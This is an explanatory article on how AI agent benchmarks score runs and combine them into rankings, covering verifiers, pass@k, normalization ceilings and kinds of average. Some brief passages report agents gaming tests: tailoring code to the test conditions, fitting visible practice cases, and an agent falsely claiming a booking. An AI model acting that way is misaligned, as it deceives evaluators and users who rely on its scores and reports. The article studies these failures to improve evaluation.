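# Specifying objective functions and aggregate scores in AI agent evaluation

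## The parts of an agent evaluation, from a single run to a ranking

An agent evaluation tests an AI system that acts. The system reads files, runs commands, uses software tools and changes something, for example by repairing a program or booking a flight. An evaluator sets it many tasks, usually several times each, and reduces the results to a few numbers and often a ranking. Developers quote the numbers when they release a model, companies use them to pick a supplier, and safety teams watch them for signs of dangerous ability. The numbers depend on the chosen objective function, which is the rule that assigns a number to what an agent did, and on the chosen method for combining many such numbers into one aggregate score.

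An agent here means a language model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context (the text in front of it at each step) and passes on its actions. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the pair as H[M], a harness H running a model M, and treats the environment and the success criteria as separate from both. According to the paper, the harness controls what the model sees, what it carries over from earlier steps, which of its proposed actions go ahead, and when to retry or stop. A score therefore measures the pair. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 in two harnesses on *PERFOPT-Bench*, a set of twelve tasks in speeding up software. On the eleven tasks that both completed, the geometric mean speed-up (the usual average for ratios) was 9.2 times with OpenCode and 7.8 times with Codex, although Codex did better on four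 of them. Each figure rests on single runs, so some of the difference may be luck.

### From an instruction to a place on the leaderboard

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 26 long engineering tasks, one of which is enough to show the steps from a single run to a ranking. The agent receives the source code of MicroPython, a compact version of the Python language for microcontrollers, and has 16 hours to make the interpreter execute fewer machine instructions without changing any program's output. It can measure its progress on a set of practice programs, called the provided cases, and may search a frozen copy of the web but not download code from it. It can submit as often as it likes, but only its last submission counts. One independent attempt of this kind is a run (many authors call it a trial).

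A verifier, which can be code, a simulation or a judge, then grades the run. Cole and colleagues freeze the submitted files and grade them offline, in isolation, with a clean copy of the checking code, so that nothing else the agent installed or altered carries over. The verifier runs the new interpreter on hidden cases, which are programs the agent never saw, and checks the outputs before giving any credit for speed. The agent's claims about its own work don't affect the result, because they can be false. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

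The evaluation then converts the raw result to a common scale. The unchanged interpreter is the baseline and scores 0. An interpreter that needs 6.47 times fewer instructions scores 1, the ceiling. Cole and colleagues derived the 6.47 figure from a model of the fewest instructions each part of the interpreter could need. Each agent makes eight runs per task, and their mean is its task score. The agent's aggregate score is the unweighted mean of its 26 task scores. Each run therefore counts for 1/208 of the aggregate, so raising one run's score from 0 to 1 raises the aggregate by about half a percentage point.

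The last step is a ranking rule, a procedure that turns scores into an order. Cole and colleagues sort by aggregate score. They tested fourteen models in the same harness, for a total of 2,912 runs. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 41.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 41.2%. First place looks solid, because Fable's lead over Astra has a 95% interval of 3.7 to 17.1 points when the two are compared task by task. The order of the next three is less certain, because their scores lie within 3 points of one another and their intervals overlap widely, but a leaderboard still lists them as second, third and fourth.

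### Goal, stated objective and score

The goal is what the evaluator wants to know or wants done. The stated objective is what the agent is instructed to do. The score is what the objective function returns at the end of the run. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another, but they are easy to confuse because they roughly align in a well-made task.

Speeding up a program makes a good case. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, collected 32 scientific programs for agents to accelerate, among them SU2, which simulates the flow of air around a wing section. An engineer who uses SU2 has the goal "make this program faster", meaning faster on whatever she simulates next. The agent gets something narrower. Its instructions fix a workflow (250 iterations on a particular mesh, with five complete snapshots of the flow) and ask for a shorter runtime with the computation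 preserved. A public test, typically with two inputs, reports after each attempt whether the program is still correct and how long it took. For the agent, day to day, the objective is to pass that test in less time. The verifier then runs the program on about four private inputs, some of them with other air speeds and wing angles, and computes

score = C × max(0, 1 − T/B),

where B is the runtime of the original program, T the runtime of the agent's version, and C is 1 if every correctness check passes and 0 otherwise. A program that runs twice as fast earns 0.5 and one that runs ten times as fast earns 0.9. A wrong answer earns 0, and so does a correct program that is no faster. The aggregate score is the mean over the 32 tasks.

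Each of the three can now differ from the others. An agent that tunes its program to the two public inputs meets the objective it could measure but scores lower than it expected, because the private inputs are often larger. Something like this happened in the MicroPython task. GPT-6.1 Sol built shortcuts for single practice programs instead of speeding up the core of the interpreter, and it checked the interpreter's speed only on those programs. Cole and colleagues found that, across all fourteen models, submissions to that task scored 25 points higher on the practice programs than on the hidden ones.

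An improvement can also raise the score substantially while barely advancing the goal. Liu and colleagues had to shrink workloads that normally run for hours on a cluster so that agents could test repeatedly, and their timing includes fixed overhead such as starting the program and loading its libraries. In one quantum-circuit program, once another change was in place, delaying the loading of some libraries made the whole run about 6.4 times faster. Saving the same amount of time would be negligible in a simulation that runs overnight.

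The goal also doesn't determine which score to compute. Two reasonable measures of "faster" ranked two models differently on the same runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat Claude Opus 5.5 on the mean share of runtime saved, 67.4% to 59.4%, but Opus led on the geometric mean of the speed-ups, 3.94 times to 3.83. The measures can disagree because going from five times as fast to ten times as fast raises the share of runtime saved only from 80% to 90%, while it doubles the speed-up that enters the geometric mean.

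Whether an agent has cheated may also depend on the goal. Cui and colleagues found that some agents had studied how the test ran a program and then tailored the code to those conditions. The team discarded the enormous speed-ups that resulted, but they concede that the line is hard to draw. A program built for one fixed workload would be useful to a company that runs that workload every day, but it would be cheating if the evaluator wanted to learn whether the agent can optimize software in general. Without a written goal, there is no way to tell which case applies.

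Sometimes an agent fails because of the designer's mistake rather than its own. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found that 28 needed repair despite extensive review before release. In 57% of those, the instruction and the verifier did not match. One task asked agents to optimize a database query, but its verifier rejected any solution that changed even a single byte of the database file, which the instruction did not mention. After the repairs, the pass rate on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, mostly because the verifier had been rejecting valid work, and some agents moved by up to three places on the leaderboard. Anthropic reports a case where the instruction itself fell short of the goal. In a simulated airline-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's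 policy that got the customer a better result, but failed the test as written.

### What the score is for

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) attributes much of the confusion about benchmarks to treating different purposes as interchangeable. A developer checking that an update broke nothing, a customer comparing products and a researcher assessing the state of the field may all look at the same table, but they need different information from it.

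A company choosing a model will usually run the agent once per job, so what matters to it is the mean score over runs, along with the cost. On OWE-Bench, Astra scored 3 points more than Sol but cost $235 per attempt against $52, so many buyers would rank Sol first. Reliability may matter more than mean score or cost. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in three runs (pass@3) is about 98%, and the chance that it succeeds in all three (pass^3) is about 42%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one good answer is enough, and pass^k for agents that customers depend on every time.

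A safety team has nearly the opposite interest. It wants warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability, so one success in a hundred attempts may be the result that matters. On the harmless aircraft-design task in OWE-Bench, the average attempt scored about 29%, but one of the 112 attempts reached the ceiling. For an early warning, the best result an agent can reach with several tries and generous resources is probably a better score than the average. Using the best result instead of the average changes rankings as well as scores. Kimi K3.1 ranks ninth of the fourteen models by its mean and eleventh by the best of its eight runs per task.

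Tracking progress requires a test that stays the same. The change in the score matters more than its level, so a change in the tasks or the verifier can be mistaken for a change in the agent. The repairs to Terminal-Bench shifted individual agents' scores by up to 12 points, and a reader who compared scores from before and after the repairs would have mistaken the effect of the repairs for progress by the models. Liu and colleagues keep the results from their two benchmark versions separate for this reason.

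A score faces the heaviest demands when developers use it as the reward in training, because training repeatedly adjusts the model toward whatever raises the score, including behavior that exploits flaws in the verifier. The score then diverges from the goal (a Goodhart distortion). A slightly careless check that does little harm in a one-off comparison can do a lot of harm in training. Cole and colleagues suggest that training on visible tests might explain why some agents fit the provided cases so closely, though they have not tested the idea on any model.

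### Three agents and three tasks

Even when everyone agrees on the goal and trusts every task score, the order of the agents remains open. Cui and colleagues ran into this with seven agents. The one with the highest average speed-up, 9.9 times, was not the best on a single task, and the two that won the most tasks, four each, had lower averages. Part of the reason is that the averages cover different tasks, since some agents had no valid result on some of them. The puzzle does not need missing data, though. It appears in a table of nine invented numbers:

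| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

These task scores already combine each agent's runs and use the common scale, where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the ceiling. Agent A is excellent on two tasks and nearly useless on the third. B is middling on all three. C is perfect on task 1, a little better than B on task 2, and poor on task 3. Different reasonable rules put A, B, or C first, even with equal weights and the same scores. The description of each rule includes the calculation.

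To rank agents from real runs, a designer has to make several choices, most of them before there is any table of results. The designer decides how to turn one run into a number, either pass/fail or graded, and how to combine several runs into a task score. Combining tasks requires deciding what counts as 0 and as 1 on each task, which kind of average to use, and whether some tasks should weigh more than others. Instead of averaging, the designer can treat each task as a vote or count wins between pairs of agents, but either method needs a rule for ties and for gaps too small to be meaningful. Once people and agents try to raise the score, the designer also has to decide how far to trust it, how to find and count runs that exploited the verifier, and how much freedom to give developers over what they run and report. Finally, the designer sets a time limit for each agent, which can change both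 the scores and the ranking.

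## Scoring one task

The simplest objective function gives the agent 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) scored programs this way in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote a set of 164 short Python problems called HumanEval, with an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. A program counted as correct only if it passed the tests. The usual alternative was to compare the program's text with a reference solution, which works badly because very different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did.

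Pass/fail scores are easy to interpret, but they carry little information when agents nearly always fail. Partial credit is the usual remedy. The APPS paper, which introduced a harder set of programming problems, reported both the share of problems solved outright and the share of unit tests passed. According to Chen and colleagues, it included the second measure only to reduce noise, since the models solved so few problems completely. Chen and colleagues avoid that measure themselves, and there is good reason to be wary of it. A function that should recognize prime numbers but always answers "no" is useless, yet it will pass most tests on large random numbers.

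Partial credit can also distinguish agents that pass/fail scoring would rate the same. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents 97 tasks in industrial quality analysis, where an agent must check at each stage whether its data justify the next step. In 18 of the tasks, the data fail a check and the agent has to switch to a different analysis. In three attempts at each of these 18 tasks, eight of the agents never got every decision right, so a pass/fail score would give all eight zero. Their partial-credit scores on the first attempt ranged from 0.16 to 0.46. That spread reflects work the agents got right, such as accurate numbers, but none of the eight could reliably do what those tasks were written to test, so its usefulness depends on the goal of the evaluation.

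Open-ended measures, such as runtime or the number of moves in a game, have no fixed point at which the task is done, so they can distinguish between agents that would all pass a pass/fail test. However, a single extreme result can outweigh all the others, and the designer must choose a baseline and a ceiling for each measure before averaging runtimes with move counts.

### Joining several measures in one score

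Most tasks involve more than one quality that matters, and a run from DMAIC-Bench shows how much depends on the way the designer combines them. GPT-6 Astra received data from an electronics assembly line where inspectors accept or reject circuit boards by eye. A first study found that the inspectors' decisions did not agree well enough with an answer key. The plant rewrote its criteria, but in a second study the lowest agreement for any inspector, corrected for chance, was 0.55, below the 0.60 the task required. Astra should have stopped there, because reject rates mean little if the inspectors can't tell good boards from bad. It calculated the 0.55 correctly and wrote that the inspection was unreliable, but analyzed the reject rates anyway.

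The scorer gave the run 1.00 for recall (it included every required analysis), 0.33 for precision (it included many that were not required), 1.00 for numerical accuracy and 0.50 for its route (one of two decisions was right). Peng and colleagues combine the four with a harmonic mean, which gives 0.57. Other rules would have given the same run very different scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
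|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | (1 + 0.33 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 | 0.71 |
| Harmonic mean | 4 / (1/1 + 1/0.33 + 1/1 + 1/0.5) | 0.57 |
| Minimum | lowest of the four | 0.33 |
| Product | 1 × 0.33 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Gate on the route | route not fully correct | 0 |

A weighted sum lets strength in one component make up for weakness in another. Here a gain of 0.1 in any component adds 0.025 to the score. The harmonic mean gives more credit for improving a weak component. Raising precision by 0.1 would add about 0.06, while raising the route score by 0.1 would add about 0.03. This is slightly awkward for DMAIC-Bench, which mainly evaluates the route, although a forbidden analysis usually lowers precision too. Under the minimum, improving any component other than the weakest leaves the score unchanged. A product penalizes weakness in every component, but it also shrinks as the designer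 adds components, so an agent that scores 0.9 on each of four components gets 0.66.

A gate is a factor that can only be 0 or 1, such as the correctness factor C in Accelerate Bench's formula, described above. The designer needs a gate when one quality is worthless without another. If correctness and speed were instead added with equal weight, a program that quit immediately without computing anything would score about 0.5. The drawback of a gate is that a single failed check reduces the whole run's score to 0, so the gate is useful only if the check is reliable.

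The full reward in DMAIC-Bench uses a gate as well:

reward = H × (1 − U) × I,

where H is the harmonic mean of the four components, U is a penalty between 0 and 1 for violating statistical assumptions, and I is 0 if the agent used data that the environment had withheld and 1 otherwise.

To check whether their ranking depends on this formula, Peng and colleagues recomputed the reward of every first attempt under 11 other forms and ranked the 13 agents again each time. Under ten of these forms, the same three agents stayed at the top, no agent moved by more than two places, and the rank correlation with the published order (Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two orders are identical) was at least 0.98. The remaining form, which scored only the route, kept the leader but only two of the top three. Five agents moved by two or more places, and ρ fell to 0.90.

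The result is reassuring, but less so than the count of 11 suggests, because six of the forms change only the penalty or the gate, which rarely had any effect. The penalty was above zero in 19% of runs and averaged 0.023. According to the logs, no agent accessed withheld data, so removing the gate could not have changed anything. The stronger tests of the ranking are the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the minimum, the double weight on the route, and the route alone. Of these, only the last made much difference. For this benchmark, the ranking therefore depended more on which components went into the score than on how the formula combined them. The formula did affect the level of the scores, since the Astra run could have earned 0.33 or 0.71 from the same components.

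### Several runs at the same task: pass@k and pass^k

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The mean over runs is the obvious task score, but it hides the difference between an agent that sometimes solves everything and one that always solves the same things. The difference shows up in pass@k and pass^k, the chances of at least one success and of nothing but successes in k runs. If an agent solves a given task with probability p, independently on each run, then

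pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

The evaluator computes either one for each task and then averages over tasks.

Take two invented agents. X solves every task with probability 0.5. Y always solves 45% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | One run | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Y | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

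X is slightly ahead on a single run. If one success in four runs is enough, X is far ahead, with a score of 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94. If all four runs must succeed, X's score drops to 0.5⁴ = 0.06 and Y is far ahead. Y is even more useful to a company that can find out which 45% of the cases Y handles.

The example also shows why pass@4 has to be calculated for each task before averaging. Putting Y's overall success rate of 0.45 into the formula gives 1 − 0.55⁴ = 0.91, about twice the true value, because this assumes Y has a 0.45 chance of success on each attempt at every task.

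The same reversal occurs with real agents. On the 48 DMAIC-Bench tasks in which the agent should carry the analysis through, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in 41.7% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 38.9%. GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 26 tasks (54%), compared with 20 (42%) for Astra. But Astra succeeded all three times on 17 tasks (35%), compared with 15 (31%) for GLM-5.3-Flash. That two-task gap could be due to chance, but Astra was clearly more consistent. It succeeded every time on 85% of the tasks it solved at least once, compared with 58% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

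Nobody knows p in practice, and an evaluator has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Making exactly k runs and recording whether any succeeded gives a noisy answer. Chen and colleagues instead make n runs, with n larger than k (they used 200 for values of k up to 100), count the c successes, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If fewer than k runs failed, no such choice exists and the estimate is 1. The same reasoning gives C(c, k) / C(n, k) as the estimate of pass^k, the share of choices that contain only successes.

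Chen and colleagues warn that substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate. For example, if p is 0.5 and k is 2, the true value is 0.75. Two runs produce no successes a quarter of the time, one success half of the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The substitution gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.625. The counting formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages to the true value of 0.75. The substitution is too low on average whenever k is at least 2 and the outcome is uncertain, but the error shrinks as n grows.

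To benefit from a high pass@k, a user must also be able to recognize the successful run. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that knows the unit tests. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample and 77.5% with the best of 100. When they instead chose the sample with the highest average probability per token, without running the tests, it solved 44.5%. That is the more realistic figure for a user who cannot check the answers. The best sampling temperature, which controls how much the outputs vary, also depends on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100, because variety helps when only the best attempt counts.

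### ARC-AGI-3: scoring by efficiency

Some benchmarks score how efficiently an agent succeeds as well as whether it succeeds. One is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid that the ARC Prize Foundation made to test how well an agent handles unfamiliar situations. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives worked examples.

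The unit is the action, a move or command that affects the game's state. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count. An agent that thinks for an hour before each move can therefore get the same score as one that moves immediately, although the leaderboard shows the cost of each run on a separate axis.

For every level, the scorer compares the agent's actions with a human baseline. About ten members of the public tried each game, none of whom had seen it before. ARC Prize ranks those who completed the level by the number of actions they took and uses the upper median, which is third place if four or five people finished. The score for the level is

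(human actions / agent actions)².

An agent that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets (10/20)² = 0.25, and one that needs 100 gets 0.01. Without the square, an agent that took twice as many actions as the human would get half the credit, which the foundation considered too generous.

A cap then limits each level to 1.15. Otherwise an agent that found a two-action shortcut through a level with a baseline of 20 would earn 100 points for it and drown out the rest of the game. (The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text and the documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum.)

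The levels of a game get harder, and each carries a weight equal to its number. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 0.32.

The score for each game is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes only four levels cannot score above 10/15, or 0.67, however few actions it took. The total score is the plain mean over all games.

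To save money, the foundation stops an agent on a level once it has used five times the baseline number of actions. The smallest score above zero for a level is therefore (1/5)², or 0.04, and the agent in the example with 100 actions would in fact get nothing. The cutoff has little effect on the score for that level because such slow solutions earn so little, which is why the paper calls its effect negligible. But it can lower the total score much more, because levels come in a fixed order. An agent stopped on level 2 also loses the chance to score on levels 3 to 5, which carry 12/15 of the weight.

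ARC Prize changed two of these rules in 2026. The baseline had been the second-best human on each level, and the cap had been 1.00. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons. In at least one level, an early choice, made before a player could know better, ruled out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by one of the best players partly reflected luck. The cap also meant that a player who comfortably beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%, because the extra efficiency earned no credit. ARC Prize puts the combined effect of the changes at half a percentage point for both humans and AI, and calls it marginal. The effect is marginal for human players but not for the models of the time, the best of which scored 0.50% at the benchmark's release.

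The change of baseline also has less effect on the hardest levels, because if only two or three people finish a level, the upper median is still the second-best player. In one of the public games, bp35, two of 14 players got to the end. The higher cap slightly changes what a perfect score means. An agent can now reach 100% without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize says that an AI scoring 100% has matched or beaten it on all of them. For example, an agent that earns 1.15 on the first four levels of a five-level game needs only 0.70 on the last, or roughly 12 actions against a baseline of 10.

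### When the verifier is wrong

Every score so far assumes that the verifier judges correctly. It can fail in two directions, by rejecting valid work or by accepting invalid work. Let r be the share of valid solutions that it rejects and a the share of invalid ones that it accepts. An agent that truly solves a share p of the tasks then appears to solve

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

With r = 0.10 and a = 0.05, agents that actually solve 80% and 60% of tasks appear to solve 73% and 56%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 17, but the order stays the same. The order can change when errors are more common for some agents than for others, for example because one agent tends to use an unusual but valid method.

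Terminal-Bench 2.0 contained errors of both kinds. An audit by Buchanan and colleagues led to repairs in 28 of its 89 tasks, and they published the pass rate for each repaired task before and after, averaged over the agents they tested. In one task, the agent has to write a single file that works as both a C program and a Python program. The pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the team corrected the tests. In a typesetting task, a broken build left the verifier with no correct answer to compare with, so it gave credit for wrong outputs. The pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair. Across the 28 tasks, pass rates rose on 17, fell on ten and stayed the same on one, although many of the changes are small enough to be chance.

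Twelve of the 28 tasks had defects because something they relied on outside the benchmark, such as a software package or web page, had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight tasks had environment problems, often because the memory or time limit was too tight even for the reference solution. Some tasks had more than one problem.

The repairs did not help all agents equally. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness gained over 7 points more than the general trend and moved up three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so verifiers that wrongly rejected good solutions had mainly lowered the scores of agents able to produce them. The order of the 19 agents still hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979). A correlation that high is easier to reach when the agents range from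 weak to very strong, and it is little help in choosing between two agents with adjacent ranks.

When a task's instructions don't match its tests, the designer can change either one. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, had earlier released a corrected version of the benchmark, in which it rewrote the instructions to state what the tests check. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. They argue that telling the agent what the tests check gives away part of the answer, whereas accepting more solutions leaves the task as hard as its author intended. A third option is to drop doubtful tasks, as OpenAI did in 2024. It hired professional developers to review SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and released a smaller set called SWE-bench Verified. Dropping tasks is safer than repairing them, but the benchmark then covers less.

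A scorer should give full marks to a known correct solution and zero to an agent that does nothing. Testing for both catches the crudest errors, and DMAIC-Bench passes both tests on every task. But its scorer uses the list of analyses an agent ran and not the agent's written conclusions, so passing did not settle whether it scores agents fairly. Peng and colleagues had certified quality experts review a sample of the reports without knowing which agent had written them. Where the agent should have stopped or switched, the scorer marked 17% of decisions correct and the experts 50%, largely because many agents ran a forbidden analysis but did not rely on it. Where the agent should have continued, the scorer marked 90% correct and the experts 75%. Agents therefore did worse under both methods when they should have stopped or switched, but the gap was 25 points with the experts' marks and 73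 with the scorer's.

Other benchmarks have defects of this kind too. Buchanan and colleagues' audit uses AI agents to collect evidence and propose repairs. They also ran it on 34 tasks from an early version of Harbor-Index, which was built from 29 other benchmarks. The audit flagged 14 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed that 12 of them were defective. In several, the verifier rejected the correct reference solution. The reviewers also found defects that the audit had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a verifier that could grade the same work differently from one run to the next.

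## Putting tasks on one scale and averaging them

An average over tasks needs numbers that mean roughly the same thing on every task, and raw results rarely do. OWE-Bench, which the company Mercor released in November 2026, has eight tasks in software, five in physical engineering, six in machine learning and seven in scientific computing. Their results come as instruction counts, construction costs, chess puzzles solved and errors in a storm-surge forecast. The usual solution, as in the MicroPython task, is to measure every agent against a baseline and a ceiling:

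task score = (r − b) / (c − b),

where r is the agent's raw result, b the baseline and c the ceiling. The scorer then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, which is known as clipping.

The formula is older than language-model agents. Researchers who trained programs to play Atari video games used it to combine results from games with different scoring scales. Random play was the baseline, and a human player's score replaced the ceiling, so a program that beat the human could score well above 1. Cole and colleagues name the Atari score as a forerunner of theirs, along with the one used in RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on AI research tasks.

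The OWE-Bench grader turns each task's measurements into a reward that equals 1 at the ceiling, then rescales the reward so that a baseline scores 0. In the aircraft-design task, the baseline is 0.227, the reward for the design that agents start from. A design with a reward of 0.545 therefore scores (0.545 − 0.227) / (1 − 0.227) = 0.41. A well-chosen baseline can also remove credit for doing nothing useful. In another task, agents get a few worked examples and write a program that rebuilds three-dimensional parts from drawings. A program that just returns one of the examples earns a reward of 0.098. Cole and colleagues made this the baseline, so that program scores 0.

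Clipping hides differences between solutions at both ends of the scale. An aircraft that breaks the rules earns a reward of 0 and the unchanged starting design earns 0.227, but both get a task score of 0. At the top, two solutions that pass the ceiling by different amounts both get 1. Cole and colleagues therefore use the unclipped reward when they choose an agent's best attempt by its results on the provided cases.

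### Where the ceilings come from

The baseline is usually easy to defend, because the designer can run the starting solution and see what it scores. The ceiling is harder, since it is supposed to represent what is attainable and often nobody has attained it. OWE-Bench uses five kinds:

| Kind of ceiling | Tasks | Example of what earns a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | Solving every hidden chess puzzle |
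| Estimated engineering bound | 6 | Closing 95% of the gap to an estimated 20.5-fold speed-up of a chemistry program |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | Designing every building 0.37% more cheaply than the best known design |
| Model or reference solution | 8 | Filling cloud gaps in satellite images as well as a model trained on the hidden answers |
| Target set by the authors | 2 | Reaching a 100-point cap calibrated by hand for each aircraft mission |

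A score of 0.5 therefore means something different from one task to the next. Cole and colleagues warn that agents may be unable to reach some ceilings and may exceed others, so the scores are only a rough comparison of the remaining room for improvement. They add that the scores are not percentages of human ability. Claude Fable 5.2 averages 62.2% on the software tasks and 37.4% on scientific computing, but it is unclear from the scores whether it is worse at science or the science ceilings are further away.

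The ceiling also affected which tasks got into the benchmark. Cole and colleagues rejected a task in its current form if a leading agent's average over three attempts got two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. Underestimating the ceiling could keep out a hard task by making it look nearly solved, and overestimating it could let in an easier one.

Some evaluations don't need to estimate the lowest and highest possible scores. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a contest in which agents negotiated, haggled and organized strikes in simulated social situations. The rules of each scenario determine these limits, and the paper sets them to 0 and 1. The average agent scored 0.426. Theoretical limits are less arbitrary than estimates, but they don't make the scenarios equally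 hard. Agents scored close to 1 in some and far below it in others.

### How a ceiling can choose the winner

In the three-agent example, A has the highest mean, 0.65 against 0.60 for both B and C. Suppose that the ceiling of task 3 was a theoretical bound that nobody had reached, and the designer replaces it with the best known result, which is B's. Every agent's score on that task is then divided by 0.60:

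| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3, old ceiling | Task 3, new ceiling | Old mean | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

B now leads, although no agent did anything differently. To see why, take the difference between two agents on one task. It is

(r₁ − b)/(c − b) − (r₂ − b)/(c − b) = (r₁ − r₂)/(c − b).

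Subtracting one agent's normalized score on a task from another's cancels the baseline in the numerator, leaving the difference in their raw results divided by the distance from baseline to ceiling. Halving that distance doubles the task's influence on the ranking, just as doubling its weight would. Weighting all tasks equally does not prevent this, because the ceilings also affect how much each task counts.

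B overtakes A if the ceiling of task 3 falls by about 23%, and real estimates of a ceiling can easily be that uncertain. For a task that involved speeding up a graphics renderer, Cole and colleagues used a cost model to estimate that the number of instructions could be cut by a factor of 3.7 to 8.3, and they set the ceiling at 6.64.

How much the choice of scale affects a real leaderboard depends on the gaps between agents. Fable 5.2 has the highest average in all four fields of OWE-Bench, so rescaling a whole field could not change its lead, ignoring clipping. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is also fairly robust. Opus is better at software, but both agents' software scores would have to more than double before Opus moved ahead. Opus's third place is much less secure, because GPT-6.1 Sol would pass it if every agent's scores on the five physical-engineering tasks were a fifth higher.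 Three of those tasks have an exact answer as their ceiling, and using the best known result instead might well have produced such a change.

### Four kinds of average

With the task scores fixed, the designer still has to choose an average. Four common ones give these results for the original scores:

| Average | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
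| Median | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

With the arithmetic mean, a gain on one task offsets an equal loss on another, even if the loss takes a score to zero. A's score on task 3 could fall from 0.10 to 0, and raising its score on task 2 from 0.90 to 1.00 would keep the mean unchanged. This is reasonable when the tasks can substitute for one another, or when a user can give task 3 to another agent.

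The geometric mean multiplies the n task scores and takes the nth root. Equal proportional changes in any task's score have the same effect on it, so doubling one score offsets halving another. Raising A's score on task 3 from 0.10 to 0.20 would increase its mean as much as raising its score on task 2 from 0.45 to 0.90. The geometric mean favors even performance, which is why B comes first. It suits jobs in which every part has to work.

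The geometric mean also solves the problem with ceilings. Changing a task's ceiling multiplies all agents' scores on that task by one factor and all their geometric means by another, so the ranking stays the same. With the lower ceiling on task 3, the three geometric means rise to 0.52, 0.71 and 0.55, in the same order as before. But the geometric mean is more sensitive to the baseline than the arithmetic mean is. Raising the baseline of task 3 from 0 to 0.05 lowers A's geometric mean from 0.44 to 0.36, but its arithmetic mean only from 0.65 to 0.63.

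The geometric mean breaks down when a model scores 0, the baseline, on any task, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Eight of the fourteen models on OWE-Bench have at least one task on which none of the model's eight runs beat the baseline. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is one of them. It is fifth on the leaderboard with 39.0%, but by geometric mean it would score 0 and share last place with Inkling, whose arithmetic mean is 1.1%. A designer can replace zeros with a small number, but the aggregate then depends on the number chosen. With 26 tasks and a single zero, using 0.001 instead of 0.01 lowers the aggregate by about 8%. The geometric mean works better for speed-ups, where no change counts as 1 and a valid result is never 0.

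The median takes the middle task score, however far away the others are. A gets 0.90, and would even if it scored 0 on task 3. This protects the aggregate from a freak result or a broken verifier, but it also hides a real weakness. The interquartile mean is a compromise that drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. With three tasks, it counts the middle score fully and a quarter of each of the others, so A gets (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10) / 1.5 = 0.78. On a benchmark of 26 tasks, it would ignore the equivalent of 13. If these include the hardest tasks, which only a few agents can do at all, the interquartile mean discards much of what separates the best agents.

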